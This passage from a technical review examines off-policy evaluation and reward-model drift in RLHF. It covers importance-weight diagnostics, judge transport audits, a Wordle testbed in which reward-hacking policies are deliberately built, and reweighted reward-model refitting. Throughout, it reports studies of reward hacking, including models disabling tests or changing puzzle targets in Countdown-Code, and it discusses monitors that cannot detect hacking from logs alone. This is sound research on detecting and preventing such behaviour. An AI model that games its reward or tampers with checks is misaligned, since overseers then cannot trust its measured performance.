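| Policy | Raw ESS | Stabilized ESS | TTC | Coverage factor | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Parallel-universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 1.3 | 60.5 |
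| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 1.8 | 37.6 |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 2.1 | 23.8 |

TTC correctly separates the clone from the other three policies, while stabilized ESS looks healthy for all four. But if the total penalty is the product of the bound's two factors, poor coverage of $T$ accounts for little of it. The rest comes from very uneven weights inside $T$, which raw ESS already detects. Among the three policies that differ from the base, the one with the best coverage has the largest penalty. The 70% threshold is a practical choice. Landesberg and Narayan set it for about 5,000 prompts and quality differences of about 0.02, but the coverage factor rises only from 1.1 to 1.3 as TTC falls from 70% to 49%. Any threshold between 50% and 79% would have classified these four policies the same way.

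Better probabilities wouldn't have solved the problem on long text. Landesberg and Narayan simulated sequences with exact weights. For medium and large changes in policy, as length grew from 25 to 400 tokens, TTC fell from above 80% to below 1%, and the error of importance sampling grew from about 0.02 to 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01. The simulated outcome depended only on the first token, so weighting that token alone would have avoided the growth in error. The simulation therefore doesn't rule out reweighting by a smaller summary of the text.

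TTC can also be high when important coverage is missing, because averaging over tokens hides isolated changes. In the 200-token version of the three-type example, the policies differ only on the first token. Under the current policy, the average surprisal of an old plain response is higher than that of a flattering one by less than 0.005 nats per token. Ordinary variation between responses would be much larger than this difference, so TTC would be close to 90%, even though half of the current policy's output belongs to a type that makes up only 5% of the old data.

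### The transport audit

The transport audit needs no importance weights. Developers take a random sample of the current policy's responses, get trusted labels for them, and subtract the calibrated score from each label. The average difference estimates the reward model's error on the current policy's outputs, the same quantity that $\hat c$ estimates from old labels. A t-test then checks whether the average is distinguishable from zero. Landesberg and Narayan call it a transport audit because it tests whether a calibration learned on one policy carries over to another. They suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy.

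With the significance level adjusted for four tests, the clone, premium and parallel-universe policies passed. The unhelpful policy failed with an average error of −0.31, so the calibrated judge overrated its responses by nearly a third of the scale on average. When a policy fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating the judge on that policy's responses or not reporting the policy's quality. Adding the measured error back to the estimate would correct the average but not the scores of individual responses.

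They repeated the audit on MBPP, a set of short programming problems where automated tests decide whether the code works. GPT-4o was the base policy, and GPT-4o mini judged how likely each program was to pass. Two policies failed:

- Code that GPT-4o mini had written itself passed 80.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the base policy. The average error was −0.065, so the calibrated judge estimated a pass rate of about 87.4% and missed the whole difference.
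- Code from a policy with instructions to introduce bugs passed 56.0% of the time. The average error was −0.28, so the judge estimated about 84% and missed most of a 31-point drop.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the first failure to a model judging its own work. The numbers could also be explained by a judge that couldn't tell the two models' code apart.

Calibration can cause part of this error because it pulls estimates towards the labelled policy's average. Suppose a judge approves 80% of good responses and 40% of bad ones, and half of the labelled policy's responses are good. Two-thirds of the approved responses and a quarter of the rejected ones are then good, so the calibrated scores are 0.67 and 0.25. Now suppose that only 20% of the current policy's responses are good, and the judge still approves good and bad responses at the same rates. It approves 48% of all responses, and the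 calibrated estimate is $0.48 \times 0.67 + 0.52 \times 0.25 = 0.45$. The true share of good responses has fallen by 0.30, but the estimate has fallen by only 0.05.

Landesberg and Narayan observed this bias in a separate test on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. The first response won about 51% of the test pairs. The estimate was 0.14 too high when they calibrated on data where the first response won 70% of the time, and 0.14 too low when it won 30% of the time. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. It estimates how often the judge is wrong about wins and about losses, and it works if those two rates stay the same, but a policy that learns to fool the judge would change them. Its intervals were also about nine times wider in the main comparison.

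A failed audit therefore shows that the scores are wrong on average, but not that the policy has learned to exploit the judge. An audit can also pass because errors cancel, for example if the judge overrates flattery and underrates plain answers by the same total amount. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the errors separately for different score ranges when this matters.

### From chatbot comparisons to RLHF

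None of the five policies was trained against the judge, which is the biggest gap between the benchmark and RLHF. The unhelpful policy tried to mislead users, but the judge ranked it last, so its low score was a warning even without an audit. In overoptimization, a developer watching the score would see only improvement. The audit should still work if the labels are fresh and developers haven't used them in training, because it makes no assumption about how the policy changed. But the benchmark doesn't show how early the audit would detect a decline in actual quality, or how large the error would be.

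The trusted labels also came from a model, GPT-5, and *CJE* describes the benchmark as a "model-reference study, not human validation". GPT-5 and the cheap judge came from the same company and used identical instructions, so the benchmark would count any preference they share as quality. The page also reports an analysis of 29,511 physician-graded records from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Two automatic judges were overconfident by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration with 5% of the labels, their estimates were within about two points of the physicians' overall figure. This supports calibration against human labels, but the analysis was a single replay of existing data and didn't test a change of policy.

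The probabilities are the weakest part of the evidence against importance weighting. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of noisy probabilities from that of poor coverage. Developers who run their own models could compute the weights more accurately and would probably get a higher ESS for a clone, but they would still face the variance that exact weights have on long text. Landesberg and Narayan have since dropped reweighting from their software. An earlier version offered weighted and doubly robust estimators for use when the diagnostics showed good overlap. The current version scores only responses that each policy has generated, and reweighting old responses is available only in a release that is no longer updated.

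Jin and Syrgkanis also rely on new outputs instead of importance weights. In their method for correcting biased usage logs, replays of each model supply the outputs and the randomized experiment supplies the judgments. If $\bar r(x,y)$ is the average rating of output $y$ to prompt $x$ in the experiment, their theorem gives the value of model $a$ as

$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_a(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\bar r(x,y)\big].$$

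This is the direct method with a scoring rule learned from randomized data. The study compared six ways of learning the rule, in a partly simulated test and on stored outputs for summarization and coding. Learning from the randomized experiment alone avoids the bias in users' choices but gives noisy estimates when the experiment is small, while learning from the log alone gives stable but biased estimates. The other four methods combine the two sources, for example by fitting a rule to the log and then correcting it with the experiment. No method was best in every setting. The results depended mainly on how many randomized judgments were available and how well the patterns in the log matched the reward of interest.

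The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, and only if the experiment could have produced their replayed outputs. Each RLHF checkpoint is a new model that no earlier experiment included. It may also produce outputs that the labelled policy would almost never write, for which the old judgments provide no reliable value of $\bar r$. Developers can meet the theorem's conditions by adding the current checkpoint to the experiment, which means asking people to judge some of its responses.

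## Can weight diagnostics tell reward hacking from harmless change?

Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark contained no policy trained to exploit its judge, so it couldn't show whether importance weights look different when a policy has learned to hack its reward. Roussel (2026) tested this directly in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Roussel trained a small language model to play Wordle, built several hacked and harmless versions of it, and compared their importance weights.

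A Wordle player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place, yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere, and grey tiles mark letters that aren't in the word. The model had half a billion parameters and could choose from only 156 words, so Roussel could compute the exact probability of every guess. A game's importance weight is the product of one exact probability ratio per guess, with at most six ratios in total.

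The true score rewards solving the game, and solving it early. The proxy, a flawed score used in place of a reward model, is a hand-written rule that gives points for coloured tiles.

### Two gates

Roussel first fine-tuned the model on 24,000 example moves from a scripted solver. Reinforcement learning on the true objective then improved this starting policy from solving 53% of games to 58%. The resulting faithful policy stands in for the labelled policy.

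The first gate checks whether a proxy is reasonable. The faithful policy must score at least 1.5 times as high on the proxy as random play does, and the proxy's correlation with the true score must be at least 0.30. These criteria are close to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a reasonable proxy. A rule that values yellow tiles above green ones passed, with a ratio of 1.72 and a correlation of 0.67. A rule that counts only yellow tiles failed, with a ratio of 0.79 and a correlation of −0.16.

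The second gate checks the policy after training. A policy counts as hacked if, over 200 games with the same secret words, its average proxy score is higher than the starting policy's and its true score is lower.

### Seven runs without a hacker

Roussel trained the starting policy on flawed scores seven times, and no run passed the second gate. Some runs produced better players, with the third and fourth raising the solve rate from 57.5% to 66.5% and 68%. Exploiting a score averaged over turns gained only 0.03 to 0.04 points over normal solving, which was probably too little to change the policy's behaviour. Summing the score over turns instead raised the advantage to about 1.2, because a player who delays solving keeps collecting points. The sixth run used this larger reward, and the seventh also removed the KL penalty, but neither produced a policy that hacked the reward.

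Roussel reports that hacking appeared briefly in the sixth run. Around groups 60 to 80, the average game length rose to 5.38 and then 6.00 turns, before falling to 3.75 by group 100. These figures equal 43, 48 and 30 turns divided by eight, which suggests that each comes from one group of eight games on a single secret word. A few hard words could have produced the same pattern. The run also lasted only about 800 games, and the second gate measured the average score although training rewarded the sum. The seven failures are therefore weak evidence about what longer training would do.

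Failures like these are common, though. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on a task where they could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that checked it. Six of the eight didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The KL penalty doesn't seem to determine whether a policy learns to hack either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against an automatic judge hacked it to a similar degree with no penalty and at four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

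### Hackers built by imitation

Roussel then wrote a program that uses the visible clues to pick the guess with the highest expected yellow-heavy score, while avoiding words that might end the game. Fine-tuning the starting policy on the program's moves, a method known as distillation, produced three hackers for the comparison:

- The strong hacker learned from 16,000 examples and solved only 12.5% of its games.
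- The mild hacker learned from 4,000 examples and solved 24%.
- The late-solving hacker learned from a version of the program that collected points for about four and a half turns and then tried to win. It solved 64.5% of games, up from 53%, and its proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527. But it won later, so its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A developer who tracked only the solve rate would have seen an improvement.

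The last of these falls is small. An earlier version, which collected points for four turns, had passed the second gate with a fall of 0.051. When Roussel trained it twice more and compared policies on the same secret words, the true score changed by −0.002 and +0.002, so Roussel removed it from the list of hackers. An accidental rerun of the late-solving hacker's recipe gave byte-identical results. This confirms that the code is reproducible but adds no independent evidence.

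The comparison also needed policies that weren't hacked. The drift policy was trained on the true objective with slightly different settings. The improver went through a second round of imitating the scripted solver, which roughly doubled the true score to 0.527. The degraded policy was fine-tuned on the 360 of 1,440 games with the highest summed proxy scores. Its true score fell from 0.253 to 0.172, and its average proxy score fell from 0.391 to 0.365.

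### What 2,000 logged games could show

The faithful policy played 2,000 games to generate the logs, with a 15% chance on each turn of playing a random word instead of its own choice. Every word therefore had a probability of at least about $0.15/156$, or 0.001, so no single guess can have a ratio much above 1,000, but two such guesses in one game can multiply to a weight of a million.

Roussel decided in advance to trust an estimate only if the ESS fraction was at least 0.05. The table shows the self-normalized estimate of each policy's proxy score, its actual score, and the share of its guesses that the faithful policy would almost never have made without exploration. It includes the sixth training run as an example of a policy that trained on the flawed score without learning to hack it.

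| Policy | True score | ESS fraction | Estimated proxy score | Actual proxy score | Near-unexplored guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Unchanged | 0.64 | 0.397–0.413 | 0.385–0.401 | 5% |
| Sixth training run | Slightly lower | 0.48 | 0.396 | 0.382 | 2% |
| Degraded | Lower | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 12% |
| Improver | Much higher | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 1% |
| Four-turn (withdrawn) | Unchanged | 0.00 | 0.504 | 0.563 | 12% |
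| Late-solving hacker | Lower | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 15% |
| Mild hacker | Much lower | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 16% |
| Strong hacker | Much lower | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 15% |

All three hackers had an ESS fraction that rounds to 0.00, which means fewer than ten effective games out of 2,000. But ESS did not separate hacked policies from harmless ones, although Roussel had first thought it might. The improver fell below the threshold despite being by far the best player, and the degraded policy passed despite being worse than the starting policy. The logs were good enough to show that the degraded policy's proxy score was below the faithful policy's 0.396. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 after seeing the results would have cleared the improver but still flagged the four-turn policy, whose true score hadn't changed.

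The estimates in the table are of the proxy score, which developers can easily calculate by running the new policy. These estimates therefore test how well the logs represent each policy, not whether the proxy is wrong. Errors were about 0.01 where ESS passed and ranged from zero to 0.12 where it failed. A low ESS therefore means that the logs provide little support for an estimate, though the estimate may still be accurate.

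The mean weight, which should be close to 1, would have exposed some of the gaps. The ESS fraction can't be lower than the mean weight divided by the largest weight. The late-solving hacker's largest weight was 63.9 and its ESS fraction was below 0.005, so its mean weight was at most 0.32. At least two-thirds of its play was therefore probably unlike anything in the logs. The same calculation gives the four-turn policy a mean weight of at most 0.08, so the largest gap this check finds is for a harmless policy. The check would also have missed the mild hacker's gap, because one of its games had a weight of 2,041, which alone adds 1.02 to the mean.

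### A harmless policy with the same weight variance

A diagnostic might separate a hacker from the drift policy only because the hacker has moved further away. Without a suitable control, a test can make the diagnostic look much better than it is. The research group EleutherAI used importance sampling to predict which exploits a language model would learn, and its method separated the cases perfectly. But most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, which the group warns probably made the task too easy.

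Roussel varied the drift policy's sampling temperature to look for a harmless policy whose importance weights had about the same variance as a hacker's. This failed for the strong hacker because the drift policy solved only 24% to 28% of games at the temperatures that matched the hacker's variance. For the mild hacker, no temperature tested, up to 2.6, matched the variance closely enough. For the late-solving hacker, a temperature of 0.80 gave a variance ratio of 0.84, and the resulting policy played better than the faithful policy, with a true score of 0.347 against 0.256.

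Roussel split the logs into 20 subsets of 100 games and calculated six diagnostics on each. The test, fixed in advance, used the gap between a policy's estimated proxy score and its estimated true score. Apart from normalization, this gap is the doubly robust correction with its sign reversed. A diagnostic counted as specific to hacking only if its absolute correlation with this gap was at least 0.15 higher than its absolute correlation with the weight variance.

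| Diagnostic | Policy that looked worse | Correlation with gap | Correlation with variance | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | Hacker, in every comparison | −0.44 | +0.35 | 0.50 |
| Weight entropy | Hacker, in every comparison | −0.42 | +0.37 | 0.52 |
| Share of the top 1% of weights | Hacker, in every comparison | +0.43 | −0.36 | 0.51 |
| Estimated proxy score | Higher for the hacker, less clearly | −0.04 | −0.17 | 0.32 |
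| Largest weight | Usually the harmless policy | +0.25 | +0.92 | 1.07 |
| Weight variance | Usually the harmless policy | +0.10 | +1.00 | 1.15 |

None of the six diagnostics passed. The largest weight and the variance couldn't have, because they needed a correlation above 1, which is impossible. For the others, a correlation of about 0.44 from 20 subsets has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so it is hard to distinguish from the 0.50 that ESS needed. A policy's true gap is also the same in every subset of the logs, so variation within one policy is only sampling noise. Roussel adds that ESS and the estimated gap are computed from the same unstable weights, so they could move together even if ESS doesn't detect hacking. The test therefore found no sign specific to hacking, but it was too weak to show that none exists.

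Four diagnostics still separated the two policies, three of them perfectly. Roussel suggests that the hacker kept choosing words typical of its own style, which concentrated the weight on a few games, but didn't test this. The matching procedure provides a simpler explanation. If $\bar w$ is the mean weight, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{n} = \frac{\bar w^2}{\bar w^2 + \mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

When two policies have the same variance, the one with the lower mean weight has the lower ESS. The hacker's mean weight was at most 0.32, which limits its variance to about 20. If the harmless policy's mean weight was close to 1, its ESS fraction must have been at least 0.04, more than eight times the hacker's. The four diagnostics that separated the policies all divide by the total weight, while the largest weight and the variance don't. Most of the separation may therefore reflect how much of the hacker's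 play was missing from the logs. The missing play also suggests that the two policies weren't equally far from the faithful policy, because a sample that misses much of a policy's behaviour makes the variance look too small.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that weights alone could identify hacking. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider training with an automatic checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. They prove that the training record has the same distribution whether or not any accepted responses are wrong, even if it includes every response, reward, gradient and policy probability. This is because training never uses the true labels. A monitor that uses only the record will therefore raise an alarm equally often with or without hacking. The proof also covers importance weights, since they are calculated from the policies'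 probabilities. To do better, a monitor needs some true labels or a correct assumption about where the errors lie.

### Guesses the faithful policy almost never made

Using the share of near-unexplored guesses as a diagnostic assumes that harmful changes lead to unfamiliar behaviour. In the table, the share is at most 5% for the drift policy, the sixth training run and the improver, 12% for the degraded policy, and 15% or 16% for the hackers. Roussel noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and calls it a candidate pattern, not a hacking detector.

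The share measures only how often a policy makes unfamiliar guesses, while ESS also depends on how strongly the policy prefers them. If a policy gives a near-unexplored word a probability of 1%, the ratio is about 10, but at 90% it is over 900. Both guesses count equally towards the share, but the second lowers ESS far more. This may be why the degraded policy kept an ESS fraction of 0.12 despite making unfamiliar guesses almost as often as the hacking policies.

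Roussel describes two kinds of policy that would not fit the pattern, but built neither. One is a harmless policy that consistently prefers words the faithful policy avoids. Suppose such a policy learns a better opening word that the faithful policy almost never used. If its games average four and a half turns, that one change makes 22% of its guesses near-unexplored, a higher share than for any of the hackers. The withdrawn four-turn policy comes close to this case. Its true score was unchanged and it solved about 77% of games, yet 12% of its guesses were near-unexplored, the same share as for the degraded policy.

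The other is a hacker that uses only words that are already plausible under the faithful policy. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) produced something similar in a different task, with 64 multiplication problems and 100 possible answers. The checker accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each problem. The starting model had learned from data that included the accepted wrong answer about 3% of the time, about 30 times the minimum probability in the Wordle logs. When every problem shared the same wrong answer, training at one learning rate raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% by an average of 60 percentage points, and the share rose in all ten runs. At a lower learning rate, the average share hardly changed.

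A monitor that counts unfamiliar answers would have missed this, because the starting model already gave the wrong answer fairly often. A log of 2,000 of its answers would contain about 60 of these wrong ones, enough for the old labels to show that the checker was overrating them.

### From Wordle to a learned reward model

Roussel's off-policy results come from one random seed, one small model and one set of logs, and all the reward-hacking policies exploited the same flawed score. With so few policies, the difference between 12% for the degraded policy and 15% for the reward-hacking ones could easily be due to chance.

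Models that learn to hack by imitation may also differ from those that learn to during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues compared a model that first learned from examples, about 1.2% of which involved cheating, with one that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The model trained on examples almost always disabled the test, whereas the other changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The model trained on examples also cheated more when it always chose its most probable output (96%) than when it sampled at a temperature of 1 (85%), while the other cheated about 60% of the time either way. The models also differed in size, so imitation may not be the only cause. But if imitation concentrates a policy on one exploit, it should also concentrate the importance weights, which would make the Wordle hackers easier to separate than those that arise during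 reinforcement learning.

Roussel tested only estimators based on weights and suggests trying doubly robust ones. These might estimate a hacker's proxy score well despite a low ESS. Correcting the proxy's error would be harder, because the correction uses the same weights and each hacker's ESS was below ten games.

A bigger difference from RLHF is that the flawed score is a fixed rule, not a model fitted to data. The rule overvalues yellow tiles in familiar and unfamiliar games alike, so it can't get worse by extrapolating. The experiment therefore tests whether exploiting a fixed flaw detectably changes the weights, but not whether a learned reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. That loss of accuracy could link distance and error more closely than in Wordle.

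The weights were also unusually stable because games lasted at most six turns and exploration limited the ratio for each guess. Language model logs normally contain no deliberate exploration, and adding it would ruin the text, since a 15% rate would put about 75 random tokens into a 500-token response. Even then, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some tokens would have a probability of only about one in 700,000. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) treats the logging policy as unknown because agent logs may mix several models and prompts. Without the logging policy's probabilities, developers can't calculate exact importance weights or the share of near-unexplored actions.

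## Does importance weighting repair a reward model?

Roussel's flawed score was a fixed rule, but developers can refit a learned reward model. If importance weights carry usable information about drift, refitting the model on the old labels, weighted towards the current policy, should make its scores more accurate on that policy's outputs, and training should then produce better policies. Ackermann and colleagues tried this and got better policies, but their weights for language models were so close to equal that something else probably explains much of the gain.

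### The best fit depends on the policy

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the truth. Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are misspecified, since a network of limited size can't match human judgment everywhere. Fitting a misspecified model makes it most accurate where the data are densest.

In the earlier example, the old policy, whose responses were labelled, gives excellent answers 4% of the time and flattering ones 1% of the time. If the reward model can't tell these two types apart and people rate each response directly, the score with the smallest squared error is their average gold reward, $(0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.2)/0.05 = 0.76$. The current policy gives 5% excellent and 45% flattering answers, so the best single score for the two types is now 0.27. Collecting more labels from the old policy would only bring the fitted score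 closer to 0.76.

In general, let $\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs from policy $\pi$. Let $\theta_\mu$ and $\theta_\pi$ be the best parameters for the labelled and current policies. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\mu) \ge \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi),$$

and the two sides are usually equal only before training has changed the policy. Ordinary RLHF converges on $\theta_\mu$ as labels accumulate, so even unlimited labels and unlimited training may not lead to the best policy. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this problem in 2000 under the name covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't.

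The argument holds only if the reward model is misspecified. A reward model that could score both types correctly would have the same best fit under both policies, so weighting the labels would only add noise. Weighting also cannot make up for labels that are missing altogether.

### The weighted loss and its bound

The remedy is to multiply the loss on each comparison by its pair weight. If people preferred $y_+$ to $y_-$, then

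$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\,w(x,y_+)\,w(x,y_-)\,\ell_\theta\,\big], \qquad \ell_\theta = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_-)\big).$$

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound for the parameters $\tilde\theta$ that minimize this loss on $n$ labelled pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta_\pi) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_n + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

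Here $W$ is the largest possible pair weight and $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well this family of reward models can fit random labels, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. With the 278,496 pairs in the paper's experiments and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term alone is about $0.005\,WC$. The left side can't exceed $C$, so the bound is uninformative once $W$ passes about 190. In the original three-type example $W$ is already 100, and the weights of long responses can be many orders of magnitude larger.

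Even an exact correction can lead training to the wrong policy. In the example above, the corrected reward model scores both excellent and flattering answers at 0.27, so training makes both rarer, although the excellent answers are the best available. Because their scores are equal, the ideal KL-regularized update reduces both by the same factor. They stay in a one-to-nine ratio, so the next correction gives 0.27 again and the excellent answers don't come back. Ackermann and colleagues say their correction removes one cause of failure but doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy.

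Refitting the reward model after every policy update would cost too much, so they work in stages:

1. Fit the reward model to the old comparisons, weighted for the current policy. In the first stage all the weights are 1.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses, penalizing drift from the policy that began the stage instead of from the original one.
3. Reset the optimizer and the value network, which PPO uses to predict the reward a response should get, and begin the next stage.

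Each new stage therefore changes the reward model, the reference for the KL penalty and the value network all at once.

### Results on summaries and chat

The tests used the gold-model design, with Skywork-Reward, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, as the gold model. It labelled the pairs and later judged how often each trained policy beat the dataset's reference response. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering short chatbot requests from AlpacaFarm. Another baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

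| Task and base model | Starting policy | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
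| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Training in three stages beat ordinary training in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 on chat. The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points for PPO and the staged runs. The other rows each come from a single run. The result doesn't seem limited to Skywork-Reward. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training pairs and judged the summaries, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons and three stages won 70.4%. Three stages took modestly longer, at 653 minutes compared with 549 for PPO.

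### Weights that were almost equal

Raw weights would have been far too variable for text, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001, which is tempering with a very small exponent. A pair with a log-weight of 100 then gets a weight of $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. In the three-type example, a pair of two flattering responses has a weight of 100, which becomes 1.005.

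The main experiments also used relative weights, which replace $w$ with $w/(0.9 + 0.1w)$ before flattening. This ratio can't exceed 10, and $10^{0.001}$ is 1.002, so a comparison could gain no more than about 0.2% in weight, however typical it was of the current policy. Weights could fall further, but a pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely still kept 90% of its weight.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest choosing an exponent that roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. For their 106-token chat responses, that exponent would be about 0.009, or 0.005 for a pair of responses, so the weights they used were several times flatter than this guideline would give.

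They also tried larger exponents on the two-stage summarization task. The win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, against 64.4% for PPO. An exponent of 0.03 turns a log-weight of 100 into a factor of 20, so these settings range from almost no weighting to strong weighting. If the weights were producing the gain, I would expect the win rate to vary more clearly with the exponent.

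An ablation, which tests the parts of a method separately, points to a different cause. It used Pythia 1B on summaries, with one seed.

| Training | Win rate | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with the value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

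Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. The three-stage method scored 4.2 points higher than moving the reference alone, which is harder to attribute to seed variation, but the third stage also moves the reference again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise found that resetting the reference raised the gold reward without reweighting labels.

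The timing of the refits doesn't fit the theory well either. Refitting more often should keep the reward model closer to the best fit for the current policy, yet refitting every 25,000 or 50,000 samples worked worse than every 100,000. Ackermann and colleagues think this happened because the value network predicts poorly for a while after each reset. They may well be right, but that would mean the harm from a reset outweighed any benefit from a fresher correction.

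Their case for the weights rests partly on a small experiment without flattening. The "response" was a point in a square, the true reward had many peaks and valleys, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, far too simple to fit the whole surface. As the policy moved, the reward model ranked the policy's samples less accurately, and the true reward under standard training rose and then fell. Refitting the reward model with the raw weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. The experiment matches the situation the theory describes, but it is also an easy case for importance weighting, because the starting policy covered the square so well that even the corners had 4% of the density at the centre.

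The paper has other evidence from language models. Every exponent tested beat PPO. Weakening the KL penalty improved PPO but didn't match the staged method, even though the penalty was tuned only for PPO. In a longer run, the win rate kept rising, to 74.4% with four stages and 74.9% with five.

These results support the staged method as a whole, but they are weak evidence for the weights, because the ablation lacks a control that runs the same stages and refits the reward model with equal weights. Refitting could help by itself. Two networks fitted to the same labels can make different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first may be less able to exploit the second. Without that control, the language model results can't show that weighting by the density ratio helped the reward model adjust to drift.

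### Correcting the preference estimate instead

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, leave the reward model as it is and correct the quantity that training maximizes. That quantity is the probability that people prefer the current policy's response to one from the labelled policy. Let $\hat g(x,y,y')$ be a model's prediction of the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if people preferred the first response in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

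$$\hat p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\hat g\big(x_i,y,y_i^{(a)}\big) + \frac{w_i^{(1)}-w_i^{(2)}}{2}\,\Big(z_i-\hat g\big(x_i,y_i^{(1)},y_i^{(2)}\big)\Big)\right].$$

The first term is the direct method, which compares new responses with old ones. The second is the doubly robust correction, adapted to pairs. It uses the difference between two single-response weights rather than their product, which lowers the variance.

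In the three-type example, the reward model predicts that a flattering response beats a plain one 60% of the time, but people choose the flattering one 43% of the time. Half the difference between their weights is 4.8, so such a pair lowers the estimate by an average of 0.84 before the division by $n$. Over all pairs, the correction lowers the expected estimate from 54% to the true 46%.

Like the original doubly robust estimator, this one tolerates an error in either of two models but not both. The two are the preference model $\hat g$ and the model that supplies the labelled policy's probabilities. Xu and colleagues also bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, and the two models' errors enter this bound only as a product. The bound for PPO includes the whole reward model error, and the bound for DPO includes the whole error in the labelled policy's probabilities. But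 these results assume a fixed ceiling on the importance weights, and the variance can grow in proportion to that ceiling.

The test of the estimator used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong labelled policy was the base model before fine-tuning. The table gives the root mean squared error in the estimated win probability for a 7-billion-parameter model.

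| Preference model | Labelled policy's probabilities | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

One correct model is clearly better than none. The second row, where the probabilities are right and the preference model is wrong, matters most for detecting reward model breakdown. With six times as many pairs, an unbiased estimate's error should have fallen from 0.16 to about 0.06, but the error levelled off at 0.13. A likely cause is that Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100, which creates a bias that more labels can't remove. A shortage of the rare pairs with very large weights would produce a similar pattern.

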